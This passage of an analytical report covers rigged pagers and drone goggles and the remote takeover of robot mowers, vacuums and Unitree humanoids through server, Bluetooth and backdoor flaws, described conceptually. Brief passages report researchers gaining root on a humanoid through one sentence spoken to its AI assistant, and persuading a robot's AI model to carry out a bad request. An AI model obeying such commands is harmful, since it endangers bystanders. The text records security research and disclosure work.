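A smaller case comes from the war in Ukraine. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones wear goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. In early February 2025, Russian sources reported that someone had sent Russian drone units goggles containing explosives. The War Zone's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* (2025) states that Russian officials were investigating and had reportedly stepped in before any goggles exploded.

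Later accounts contradict this. Euromaidan Press (2025) relayed a claim by the Telegram channel Spy's Dossier that explosions had injured at least eight operators. The channel said volunteer organisations had donated about 80 sets of goggles, all of which came from one anonymous person. Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence operation caused explosions in Russian FPV drone goggles*, cited intelligence sources who said Ukraine's Defence Intelligence was behind the explosions. A source gave The Kyiv Independent a similar account, adding that the Russian volunteers who passed on the goggles had worked with the agency. The newspaper could not verify the account.

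It is fairly credible that rigged goggles reached Russian units or came close to doing so, because Russian and Ukrainian accounts agree on this. Whether they hurt anyone is uncertain. The figure of eight comes from a single Telegram channel, and Ukrainian intelligence had reason to exaggerate a success, while Russian officials had reason to play down a failure. The evidence is even weaker for a similar report about spools of the fibre-optic cable that connects some drones to their pilots. Khomenko's *Russian Soldiers Killed by Rigged Fiber-Optic Cables Intended for FPV Drones* attributes two deaths to rigged spools, based on a claim by another Telegram channel.

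### The ban on disguised explosives

The most specific law is in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which binds more than 100 states, including Israel and Lebanon. Article 7(2) bans booby-traps in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects" that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". The ban is absolute, so it applies even if the attacker aims only at soldiers.

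Two days after the first explosions, 22 UN human rights experts said in the OHCHR statement that the ban could cover a modified civilian pager. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, goes further in Just Security's *Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II on Conventional Weapons*, finding "a strong basis to conclude Israel violated" the article. The United States reads the ban as aimed only at factory-made traps, not at objects that soldiers adapt for the purpose. Finucane argues that the ban covers the pagers even on this reading, because their makers reportedly produced thousands of them to contain explosives. Israel made no declaration of its own about Article 7(2) when it joined the treaty.

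The defence depends on the meaning of "apparently harmless". Gary Pattison, a legal officer in the Canadian armed forces, traces the phrase's history in Articles of War's *Booby-traps and “Apparently Harmless” Portable Objects* (2025). A British-led draft of 1976 explicitly exempted military equipment and supplies. The final treaty omits that exemption, but Pattison argues that it still implies it, because the negotiators wanted to outlaw bombs that imitate civilian objects such as fountain pens and cameras. On his reading, the question is whether the makers designed the device to resemble a civilian object or a military one.

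Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli professors of international law, apply a similar argument to Lebanon in *Well, it Depends*, suggesting that pagers bought for secret military communication may count as military equipment. Yet the treaty refers to the form of the object, and these looked like ordinary commercial pagers, which hospitals still use. Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Security Council in his speech *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security* that authorities had reportedly dismantled unexploded devices in universities, banks and hospitals. Finucane has the stronger case on the wording, but Pattison's history leaves room for dispute over equipment that both soldiers and civilians use.

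*Tripwires to Trojans* (Articles of War, 2025) examines the newer question of whether the same law could apply to software, starting from the treaty's definition of a booby-trap as "any device or material" that meets certain conditions.

### Could the attackers know whom they would hit?

Even an attack with a lawful weapon has to satisfy two general rules of war. Distinction requires an attacker to aim at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

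The UN experts said the attackers could not have known who held each device or who was nearby, and that the attacks could amount to war crimes. Türk found it "difficult to conceive" how such attacks could comply with either rule. Amnesty International also called them indiscriminate and wanted a war crimes investigation. Toby Cadman, a London barrister interviewed by McMillan, asked what would have happened if some of the people carrying the devices had been on passenger planes.

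Cohen and Shany offer the fullest reply. Hezbollah had about 30,000 fighters and 20,000 reservists but ordered only 5,000 pagers, so they infer that most went to valuable military members. They think the legal test is whether Israeli officials could reasonably and honestly believe that the vast majority of people hit would be lawful targets. They compare a small share of civilian carriers to a missile's known error rate, which does not make every missile attack illegal. They also argue that bombing the same commanders in crowded districts would probably have killed many more civilians. Laurie Blank, an American professor of the law of war, called the operation "most likely lawful" (Keaten and Chehayeb, 2024, *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?*).

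This defence depends on who received the pagers, and Cohen and Shany admit that they are assuming the answer. The evidence is mixed. Hezbollah said that the pagers belonged to "employees of various Hezbollah units and institutions", and Lebanon's foreign minister said that most carriers were administrators, not fighters. Both had an interest in saying so, but the deaths and injuries among hospital staff give their claims some support. The comparison with missiles is also imperfect, because a faulty missile usually lands near a military target, whereas a pager goes wherever its owner goes, including home to the family. Cohen and Shany's analysis is also almost entirely about the pagers, although the radios killed more than twice as many people.

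Intent is also disputed. The UN experts noted that violence intended to spread terror among civilians is a war crime. A former Mossad agent, using the name Gabriel, later said the aim was more to send a message than to kill, and called the maimed survivors "walking proof of our superiority", according to Fortune (2024). He was speaking about Hezbollah fighters, so the remark shows a wish to intimidate the organisation but does not prove an intention to terrorise civilians.

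No international court is likely to rule on the pager attack. A lawyer told L'Orient Today that he knew of no basis for a case at the International Court of Justice, and neither Israel nor Lebanon belongs to the International Criminal Court. In early 2026, a Taiwanese court dismissed a claim by 13 Lebanese nationals against Gold Apollo because their documents did not meet Taiwanese requirements.

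### What the operation took

The former agents said that the work began with the radios about ten years before the explosions, and that Mossad turned to pagers in 2022. "We created a pretend world," one of them said. Besides the explosives, the operation required companies that looked real, a licence from a genuine brand and the capacity to make thousands of devices that worked well enough for daily use. The planners also had to know what Hezbollah wanted to buy, and many people had to keep the secret for years.

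Finucane cites American officials who told the news site Axios that Israel set off the pagers when it did because it feared Hezbollah had discovered the alterations.

Few organisations other than a state intelligence service could do all this. The goggles operation was much smaller, but the only account of who ran it also points to an intelligence agency. Neither operation targeted ordinary shoppers. The former Mossad agents said they quoted high prices to put off other customers who asked about the pagers. Someone who buys a robot mower in a shop therefore has little reason to fear this kind of attack. The risk is greater for armies, governments and other organisations that an intelligence service might target, particularly if they place large special orders.

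### What a buyer can check

Provenance, the documented route of a product from factory to buyer, is the natural first check, and the pagers show how it can fail. If a buyer had asked, Gold Apollo would have confirmed that BAC had the right to use its name. It would have been more useful to ask who had made the pagers and where, because BAC had no factory. Gold Apollo's founder said afterwards that BAC's payments had been "very strange" and had come through the Middle East, a warning sign that the buyer could not see.

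The radios should have been easier to detect, because Icom had publicly warned about counterfeits and had stopped making the model a decade earlier, so any new stock was suspect. A buyer can ask a maker whether it still produces a model, whether a reseller is authorised and whether the serial numbers match its records. These checks are easy and work well against ordinary counterfeits, but less well if the attacker controls an authorised seller.

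An organisation that fears being singled out can also buy ordinary stock from several shops without saying who the goods are for. An attacker then has to tamper with devices that may go to anyone, or guess which ones the organisation will choose. Buying this way is hard when the organisation needs thousands of identical devices, and it gives no protection if the maker itself is hostile. Donated equipment is riskier, since there may be no seller to question. If the account of the goggles is right, the volunteer groups that passed them on made an anonymous gift look trustworthy.

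Inspection is a last resort with clear limits. McMillan mentions reports that Hezbollah put the pagers through a routine security check, which found nothing. Turkish media reported that intelligence officers stopped another shipment of pagers bound for Lebanon at Istanbul airport days after the attacks, but by then officers knew what to look for. A large buyer can have a laboratory take apart a random sample and compare it with units from another source. A household can do little more than check the packaging and seals, and it should not open a device with a lithium battery.

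None of these checks would reveal a weakness that the maker built in. Unitree's Go1 robot dog, for example, came with an undocumented remote-access service, so even a genuine unit from an authorised dealer would have had it. Individual buyers cannot realistically audit a manufacturer, which is one reason governments have begun to screen suppliers, as the United States has with its listing of robots.

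## Robot vacuums and mowers taken over through the maker's cloud

A stranger can take control of a robot without tampering with it if the maker's servers accept the stranger's commands. In 2026, researchers found such faults in several brands of robot vacuum and mower. In the most serious case, a man in Germany drove a 200-pound mower onto a journalist in the United States.

### A valid login that opens every machine

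A maker's server should make two checks before it passes a command to a robot. Authentication establishes who is sending the command, usually from a password or a digital credential stored in the app. Authorisation establishes whether that person may control that particular robot. Without the second check, any customer who logs in could control other customers' robots, just as hotel guests could enter each other's rooms if the locks accepted any of the hotel's key cards.

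This mistake occurs when a robot maker's server confirms that a user is a real customer but not that the customer owns the machine. Customers are unlikely to notice, since the official app requests access only to their own robots. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects messages on their way to the server, which then sends them to the wrong person.

A credential shared by every robot or every copy of the app has the same effect, because the server then cannot distinguish one owner from another.

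Yarbo, which made the mower in Hollister's test, had both faults. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail*, Yarbo's cloud accepted any valid credentials, whether shared or personal, for any robot in the world. Even if Yarbo had removed the shared credentials from the app, a single customer's login could still have given access to every robot.

The missing ownership check is therefore the deeper fault, yet it has the lower severity score. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rates the shared credentials at 9.8 out of 10 and the missing check at 8.1. The missing check scores lower partly because an attacker needs a valid login, but every Yarbo customer has one.

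### Yarbo: from upstate New York to a reporter's chest

Yarbo sells a yard robot for about $5,000. The robot is a tracked vehicle that pushes or pulls attachments for mowing, trimming, edging, blowing leaves and clearing snow. All versions use the same vehicle, so they may all share its flaws. The company says its headquarters is in New York, but Yarbo is another name for Hanyang Tech, a firm in Shenzhen, China.

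Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, examined Yarbo's phone app in March 2026 and the robot's own software in April. He found that the company had built a remote-access route into every robot. Owners could not switch it off, and the robot restored it if they removed it. The robots also shared a root password, and if an owner changed it, the next firmware update restored the original.

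The number of machines this exposed is uncertain. Makris showed Hollister a map of around 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe and said he was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. According to Fox News, the number in Makris's own report was roughly 6,000. The 11,000 and 6,000 figures may cover different regions or dates, but neither account explains the gap. Both figures count robots that Makris could see on the network, and he drove only a few of them.

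One of those was mowing a field in upstate New York. While Hollister watched by video, Makris interrupted the mowing and steered the machine with an on-screen joystick, and its camera view turned as he steered. The mower belonged to a customer and was at the customer's home, and the published account doesn't mention the owner's permission. This is strong evidence that an outsider could reach a working mower and control its motion.

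Makris could also retrieve the owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact house coordinates from the robots. Hollister tested this by driving to addresses in the foothills around Silicon Valley. At the first house he saw a Yarbo in the garden where Makris had said it would be, and the owner, Wayne Yu, later confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were his.

The collision took place at the home of another owner, Matt Petach, a retired network architect who had agreed to the test. Of the three, only Hollister was at the house. Petach joined by video call from Southern California, and Makris was in Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. Makris first took control of the mower several times, both while it was idle and while it was mowing. Then Hollister lay down in its path to see whether any built-in safety feature would stop it.

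Nothing stopped the mower before it climbed onto Hollister's chest, and it pinned him to the ground until Makris backed it off. As precautions, they had kept the blades from spinning and driven the mower in reverse, so that its tracks would reach him before the cutting deck. Hollister reported no injury, but he wrote that the experiment "wasn't quite as safe" as he had thought.

Those precautions limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the test. It showed that a remote driver could put a dangerous weight on a person, but little about obstacle detection when the mower is moving forwards. Robot mowers also commonly have sensors that stop the blades if the machine tilts or leaves the ground, and nobody tested whether Yarbo's would have worked with the blades running. Makris maintains that an intruder could reprogram the robot to start its blades, which is a reasonable inference from root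 access, but he did not demonstrate it on Petach's lawn.

Petach had also taken more care than most owners. His mower was on a separate guest network that rejects unknown devices, which probably helped protect his computers. But Makris could still drive the mower, because the commands came through a connection that the mower kept open to Yarbo.

### What the emergency stop could do

The mower has a large red emergency stop button on its body. The button helps if the mower malfunctions or someone steers it badly, but a person pinned under the machine might not be able to reach it.

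More seriously, Makris told Hollister that an intruder could send a command that releases the stop button after someone presses it. He did not show this in the test, so the claim rests on his word, although Yarbo later accepted his core findings. If he is right, a bystander who stopped the mower and stepped closer to look at it could not be sure it would stay still. A stop on its own circuit would not have this weakness if only a person at the machine could reset it.

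### Yarbo's denials, promises and repairs

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April, according to *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a disclosure notice from AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas. He could not find an address for reporting security problems. Customer support described the remote access as a safe feature that engineers used to diagnose faults, and the company told him that his robot "remains completely secure and under your exclusive control". Yarbo also told Hollister that the public could not reach its diagnostic system.

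Researchers normally give a maker time to repair a flaw before they publish it. Makris published on 7 May, 25 days after his first message, while the flaws were still open. He thought that Yarbo would not act without public pressure and that owners needed a warning. The timing of Yarbo's response supports his decision, even though publication also informs people who want to misuse the machines. Yarbo had spent most of those 25 days explaining the problem away, although by the day of publication it had a fix ready for one fault in the app's permissions. By the next day, it had shut down the relevant remote connections.

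In a statement on 8 May, Yarbo (2026) called the core technical findings accurate and apologised. Kenneth Kohlmann, a co-founder, wrote that the company had temporarily disabled the remote diagnostic connections, reset the root passwords and closed some servers that had answered queries without a login. He promised separate credentials for each robot, tighter limits on what each credential could control, and a record of every remote session. He also argued that some findings concerned old, customised or test systems, not the robots that customers now receive.

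Remote access was the hardest point to settle. Yarbo still planned to keep it for its own staff, with the user's authorisation (Hollister, 2026, *Here is Yarbo’s promise to fix the robot mower*). The company had already claimed that only authorised employees could get in, and Makris had shown otherwise. On 9 May its spokespeople defended the plan, saying that engineers needed remote diagnosis to fix safety and connection problems when nobody could inspect the machine in person. Two days later Kohlmann conceded, pledging that there would be no remote access unless an owner chose to install it, and that the connection would then be temporary (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*).

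Yarbo has since published two undated progress updates. In the first, Yarbo (2026) reported that it had retired the shared root credentials, revoked the old remote-access credentials and removed fixed credentials from the app. It had yet to give each robot its own credentials. In the second, it announced that it had added those credentials and the missing ownership check, so customers can send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. Yarbo says these changes complete the key improvements it promised.

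By Yarbo's account, it has repaired the faults that gave Makris control of the fleet. But its second update does not mention the opt-in rule for remote access, and no independent test of the repairs appears to be public. As of 8 May, Makris had not been able to check them. Kohlmann said a few days later that he might do so, but the repairs have made checking harder. Each robot is now meant to have its own root password, which Yarbo does not give to customers, so owners cannot easily check whether the old remote-access route has been removed.

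CISA's 11 June advisory credits Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec with reporting the two cloud flaws, so Makris was not the only person to find problems there. The advisory also says the ownership check would take effect with Yarbo's "May 2026 update", even though May was over. It is unclear whether the update was late or the wording was out of date.

CISA knew of no public exploitation of the flaws when it issued the advisory. This is only mildly reassuring because the agency can count only what people report, and an owner whose mower went off course would probably blame the satellite signal and call customer support.

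Yarbo now has a security contact and a Vulnerability Disclosure Policy for researchers, neither of which Makris could find in April. Product reviews might also have given warning, but Yarbo's publicists had repeatedly asked Hollister's employer, The Verge, to promise not to publish a negative one. They once sent a contract with a non-disparagement clause, which The Verge refused to sign.

### DJI Romo: an owner with a games controller

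Three months before the Yarbo story, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally found the same kind of fault in his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo. He wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic, to study how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers. He then built his own program to do the same. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers accepted the credential for his vacuum and treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries.

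He could watch live video, listen through microphones and obtain floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that his program collected more than 100,000 messages from the machines in nine minutes. From Barcelona, he could pick out one vacuum and see that it was cleaning with 80% of its battery left. DJI's portable power stations, large batteries for household backup power, appeared on the same system.

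The vacuums also accepted commands, according to Hollister, but Azdoufal told journalists about the flaw instead of exploiting it. Nobody was hurt, and DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. A little doubt remains because DJI described the activity it saw as "primarily" researchers' testing.

DJI and the journalists disagree about the repair. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found the flaw itself during a routine review in late January, and that two independent researchers then reported it. DJI sent out automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. It may well have started work before anyone complained, but its spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw was fixed when the first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own review unit, were still reporting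 to him.

Other faults took longer to fix. One let people view video from their own Romo without entering its security PIN, and DJI says it dealt with this by late February. The Verge withheld details of another because it was serious and still unfixed on 17 February, when DJI was promising a repair within weeks. DJI agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries but would not say which (The Verge, 2026).

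With this payment, DJI behaved better than it had in 2017. That year the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that DJI developers had left private keys public, which exposed customers' flight logs and identity documents. DJI offered him the same sum, $30,000, but attached a contract that his lawyers thought nobody could sign. It then threatened him with prosecution under a US computer crime law.

Romo had three security certifications when Azdoufal found the flaw, including one for ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer products. Certification evidently did not reveal that a server failed to check whether users owned the devices they accessed. Even if a product uses strong encryption, updates itself automatically and keeps its room maps on the device, as Romo does, the company's servers can still let a stranger look through the camera. Buyers can therefore take such a certificate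 as evidence of some good practices, but not as proof that the whole service is secure. The US government has since cited the Romo case in arguing for import restrictions.

Lichtenberg concludes that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws like this one. Azdoufal is an imperfect example because he writes software for a living, but he was not looking for a security flaw and could exploit one as soon as his program worked. Makris, an experienced researcher, also used AI to write the map he used to track Yarbo's robots. In both cases AI saved labour, but access was possible mainly because the maker had left out a check.

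### Shark: a very large number that needs care

A flaw in Shark robot vacuums may have exposed far more machines. About 674,000 responded during the research, nearly a hundred times as many as in the Romo case. The researcher reported the flaw in March 2026, and the patch followed on 20 July.

About 674,000 machines responded, which is roughly how many the flaw could have affected. It does not mean that anyone hacked that many vacuums, watched that many homes or moved any of the machines in them. No one was hurt. A response from a machine is weaker evidence than the moving camera that Hollister saw in New York.

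### Ecovacs: when strangers did misuse the machines

Researchers found the Yarbo, Romo and Shark flaws, and no hostile takeover is known in those cases. The clearest example of a hostile takeover involves Ecovacs, another Chinese maker. In May 2024 strangers took control of its Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities, Australia's public broadcaster reported that October.

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard garbled noises from his vacuum and saw in the app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the machine. It soon began to move again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his family. On the same day, someone used another vacuum to chase a dog around a house in Los Angeles. A few days later, a voice shouted slurs through a third vacuum at its owner in El Paso, Texas, until he unplugged it.

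None of these owners was physically injured, but the intruders frightened people in their own homes. The attacks also show that some people will use published flaws against ordinary households, which is commonly doubted. These intruders had no apparent motive beyond cruelty or amusement.

The attackers probably got in by a different route from the one at Yarbo and DJI. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try email addresses and passwords leaked from other websites. If so, they broke into one account at a time and never had access to the whole fleet. A better password could have helped Swenson, but it wouldn't have protected Romo owners, because the server didn't check who owned each robot. Ecovacs was also at fault, because a PIN was supposed to protect the camera even from someone who had the account password, and researchers had publicly shown in December 2023 that an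 intruder could bypass it. The company told X2 owners to expect a security update in November 2024.

Attackers can exploit some flaws in Ecovacs robots without the owner's password. In a separate advisory, CISA warns that an attacker within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could in some cases take complete control of the company's vacuums and lawnmowers.

### How long the repairs took

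| Robot | First report or discovery | Main repair | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs X2 (PIN flaw) | December 2023 | November 2024, as promised by the company | About 11 months |
| DJI Romo | Late January 2026 | 10 February 2026 | About two weeks |
| Shark | March 2026 | 20 July 2026 | About four months |
| Yarbo | 12 April 2026 | Remote connections disabled by 8 May 2026; ownership check later | 26 days to the first measure |

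These periods are only roughly comparable. DJI chose its own starting date, and nobody outside the company can confirm what it found in January. Yarbo's 26 days end with an emergency measure, and the permanent repair took longer. Even so, DJI's two weeks and Shark's four months suggest that makers can differ widely in how fast they fix a flaw. In the meantime, owners could do little except disconnect the machine.

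A fault on the maker's server is easier to fix than one in the robot. A maker can add an ownership check on its server and protect every customer at once, without asking them to do anything. Changing a password stored in the robot requires new firmware, which reaches only machines that are online. Yarbo told cautious owners they could keep their robots offline without losing the warranty, but they had to reconnect temporarily to receive the repair.

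In September 2026, 14 flaws in Mammotion's robot mowers became public. The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, because one missing check that a user owns the machine can matter more than a dozen faults that leak data or crash an app. For owners, the most important questions are whether any of the 14 lets an outsider drive the mower or start its blades, and whether the stop button would still work during such an attack.

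### Privacy failure or safety failure?

There is a good case for treating these takeovers as mainly a privacy problem. In the confirmed cases of misuse, strangers watched, shouted and drove vacuums about, and the only person known to have ended up under a hacked mower had volunteered. Even at Yarbo, the exposure of locations, camera views and Wi-Fi passwords could affect thousands of owners at any hour, while a machine could injure only someone close to it. Access to 7,000 robot vacuums with the same flaw lets an attacker reach more homes, but it doesn't make each vacuum more dangerous.

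But the same argument fails for a mower. DJI and Yarbo made essentially the same mistake on their servers, but DJI's gave access to a camera, while Yarbo's put a mower's heavy tracks on a man's chest. Petach compared the Yarbo to a chainsaw with no handguard or brake. The comparison is apt because people already expect a power tool to have protection that works when something else goes wrong. An AI-assisted audit also found similar problems in mowers from another company, Hookii.

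Calling these takeovers privacy breaches is a fair description of what has happened so far, but a bad way to decide which flaws to repair first. A maker that waits for an injury before it treats remote control of a bladed machine as a safety defect is relying on intruders to show restraint, and the people who took over the Ecovacs vacuums showed none. When a server doesn't check whether a user owns the machine they are trying to control, makers and regulators should classify the flaw by the most dangerous machine the server can command. For a company such as Ecovacs, which sells both vacuums and mowers, that is the mower.

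## Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids: takeover at close range

The man steering the mower that pinned Hollister to the ground could do so from Germany because it took its commands through a server. Attacks on robot dogs and humanoids have often started much closer, over the Bluetooth link used to set up the machine. Many of the published examples involve robots from Unitree, a Chinese company whose cheaper robot dogs cost a few thousand dollars and whose G1 humanoid costs about $20,000.

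Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. The long list of Unitree flaws therefore doesn't prove that more expensive robots, which few outsiders have taken apart, are safer.

### The Go1's undocumented connection

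The earliest case, involving Unitree's Go1 robot dog, worked over the internet. Unitree released the Go1 in 2021 and sold it in the United States for less than $4,000. A program on the robot started when the robot did and, once online, connected it to CloudSail, a Chinese remote-access service. Such services create a tunnel through the owner's network protections so that someone outside can reach the device. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the Go1's documentation did not mention the program, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

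Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the connection while tinkering with their own Go1s. Finisterre had found DJI's keys in 2017, and Makris later exposed the flaws in Yarbo's mowers. A single management key let them see which robots were online and watch through the cameras without logging in. Full control also required the robot's password, and the factory-set one worked if the owner had never changed it (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

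The backdoor gave access to a fleet of robots, but a very small one. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active when the researchers looked. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed earlier.

Someone reported a suspected backdoor to Unitree on Twitter in December 2023, but the company left the key in place until Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025. It then changed the key within three days and closed the service on 29 March.

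The flaw has a medium severity score because an attacker first had to obtain the key, though Axios called the flaw critical. AHA! published a score of 6.1, but the ratings listed beside it give 6.6, the figure in heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

### Backdoor or careless support tool?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, told Axios that the connection was an "intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Unitree calls it a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company argues that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It says that anyone who logged in to the robot could see the program's files, and that Unitree installed the program only to show customers how remote control worked.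 It adds that the robot stays offline until its owner connects it, and that hackers illegally obtained the key, which an outside provider stored.

Unitree's argument about concealment is weak because few people who buy a robot dog will search its operating system for remote-access software. Unitree also points to a risk warning in the tunnel service's user agreement, but that helps only owners who know they are using the service. Regardless of who lost the key, Unitree had connected robots all over the world to a service that one key could open.

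The evidence leans towards carelessness rather than intent. Makris and Finisterre found the remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page, which suggest an abandoned plan to sell remote control as a feature, though they wondered whether the payment page was an excuse in case someone noticed the tunnel. Makris told Axios he could not say whether Unitree had planned surveillance or this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". No published evidence shows anyone using the connection to spy on an owner or move a stranger's robot.

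Unitree's intent matters little to an owner, because a stranger with the key had the same access either way. It matters more to a government deciding whether to trust the company's next product. US officials have since used findings about Unitree to argue for import restrictions.

### UniPwn: one flaw in four models

Unitree said that its newer robots had never used the Go1's tunnel and were not affected. Less than six months later, on 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a different flaw, which they called UniPwn, in four of those newer models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

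UniPwn was a flaw in how the robots accept Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth during setup. All the robots had the same built-in encryption keys, so an attacker who knew the keys could pose as the owner. The setup program also failed to separate data from instructions, a flaw known as command injection, and ran the attacker's instructions with root access. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but needed neither the owner's password nor any action by the owner.

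INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces the flaw these different machines share to their common firmware. All Unitree's models run firmware descended from the code for MIT's Cheetah robot. Reusing code saves a maker a lot of work, but a mistake in a shared part then affects a 90-pound humanoid as well as a robot dog.

Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May. After the company stopped replying in July, the two decided to publish while the flaw was still unfixed. On 29 September Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but he told IEEE Spectrum that they ignored him.

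In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. But he added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is unrealistic for most buyers.

Similar problems kept appearing. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes how Benn Jordan showed in May 2026 that he could run commands on a robot dog through its Wi-Fi setup. His robot may have had old firmware, so this doesn't prove that Unitree's repair had failed. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* listed another command injection flaw in five versions of the Go2's software, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Nobody has reported an attack that used it. The page's table lists no repaired version, but an AI-generated suggestion further down is to install one, so owners should check with Unitree whether it exists.

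### What the G1 sends to its maker

One of the 2025 findings about the G1 concerns privacy, not physical safety. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the humanoid a "covert surveillance node". According to IEEE Spectrum, Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree robots sent operating data to servers in China without telling their owners, and that this data could include sound, images and information about the surroundings. This is a weaker claim than saying that Unitree received recordings of people's conversations.

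Unitree said in its April 2025 statement about the Go1 that its update servers for overseas robots were outside mainland China. That doesn't show where the robots send their data, since a robot can get its updates from one server and send its data to another.

### A humanoid that hit a mannequin

The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published with UniPwn only restarted a robot. DARKNAVY, a security research firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, made hijacked humanoids throw punches.

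*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration for the Chinese news service Yicai in which Shipei Qu, a DARKNAVY researcher, took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller. Then, on Qu's command, it rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist. The article mentions no injury to the reporter.

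The better-known demonstration took place at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* repeats a December 2025 report from the website Interesting Engineering that DARKNAVY had hijacked a humanoid by talking to it, and that the robot then walked up to a mannequin on the stage and struck it. Interesting Engineering cited Yicai, but Qiao's article mentions neither the mannequin nor the spoken commands.

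The spoken takeover is better supported than some other details. *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu's summary of the team's talk at a hackers' congress in Hamburg that December, confirms that one spoken or typed sentence to the robot's AI assistant could lead to root access. Root access gives an intruder control of the operating system, which is more serious than persuading a robot's AI model to carry out a bad request, as other researchers did with a Go2.

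Both Shanghai demonstrations count as staged. They are good evidence that an outsider can control a humanoid's motion, but weaker evidence of how badly it could injure someone. The published accounts don't include how hard the robot hit the mannequin. A researcher told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and that a robot dog had slammed into children at a Beijing exhibition in August 2025. Neither incident is known to have involved an attacker, but both suggest that these machines can hurt people.

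In DARKNAVY's method, the intruder first gained remote access, then bypassed the official controller and sent commands directly to the parts that drive the motors. The second step is more worrying for bystanders because the person holding the controller can no longer use it to stop the robot.

In Hamburg, the team also showed a recording of themselves controlling a G1 through its handheld radio remote. heise's *39C3* reports that the radio link had no encryption and only a very weak check on who was sending. Unitree replied that it could fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware.

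Another recording showed a G1 punching a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The researchers had to spend two weeks working out the protected software that controls movement before they could alter it, far more preparation than the one-minute takeover required. The recording shows what the hardware can do after skilled people have modified it, not what a passer-by could make it do.

DARKNAVY also told Qiao that it had taken an hour to gain control of a robot dog from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, attributed such weaknesses to makers often leaving remote login and direct motor control switched on for developers. About 80% of the robot dogs that Unitree sold in the previous year went to research, education and consumers. A university laboratory may need remote login and direct motor control, but a family or a shop does not. Car makers usually switch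 such functions off before a vehicle goes on sale.

### UniBLEed: root access from Bluetooth range

Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Its first widely reported test came from the researcher Olivier Laflamme, who studied the G1 for about three months and published his results as *UniBLEed* on 27 August 2026. He found two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the movement of the G1 EDU, the version for education and research.

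One route required access to the robot's local network and exploited an AI chat service that did not properly check the files it received. The other started over Bluetooth. The robot answered setup messages from any nearby device, even one never paired with it. A secret key still protected the important functions, but Unitree's server gave that key to anyone with an ordinary Unitree account, without checking whether the person owned the robot. A memory-handling error in the robot's software then let the intruder take control. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity as high.

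The server had the same flaw as Yarbo's and DJI's, and Unitree could fix it the same way, with no action by owners. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Since then, an intruder using this route has needed an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, so the fix may not protect a robot whose key someone had already collected.

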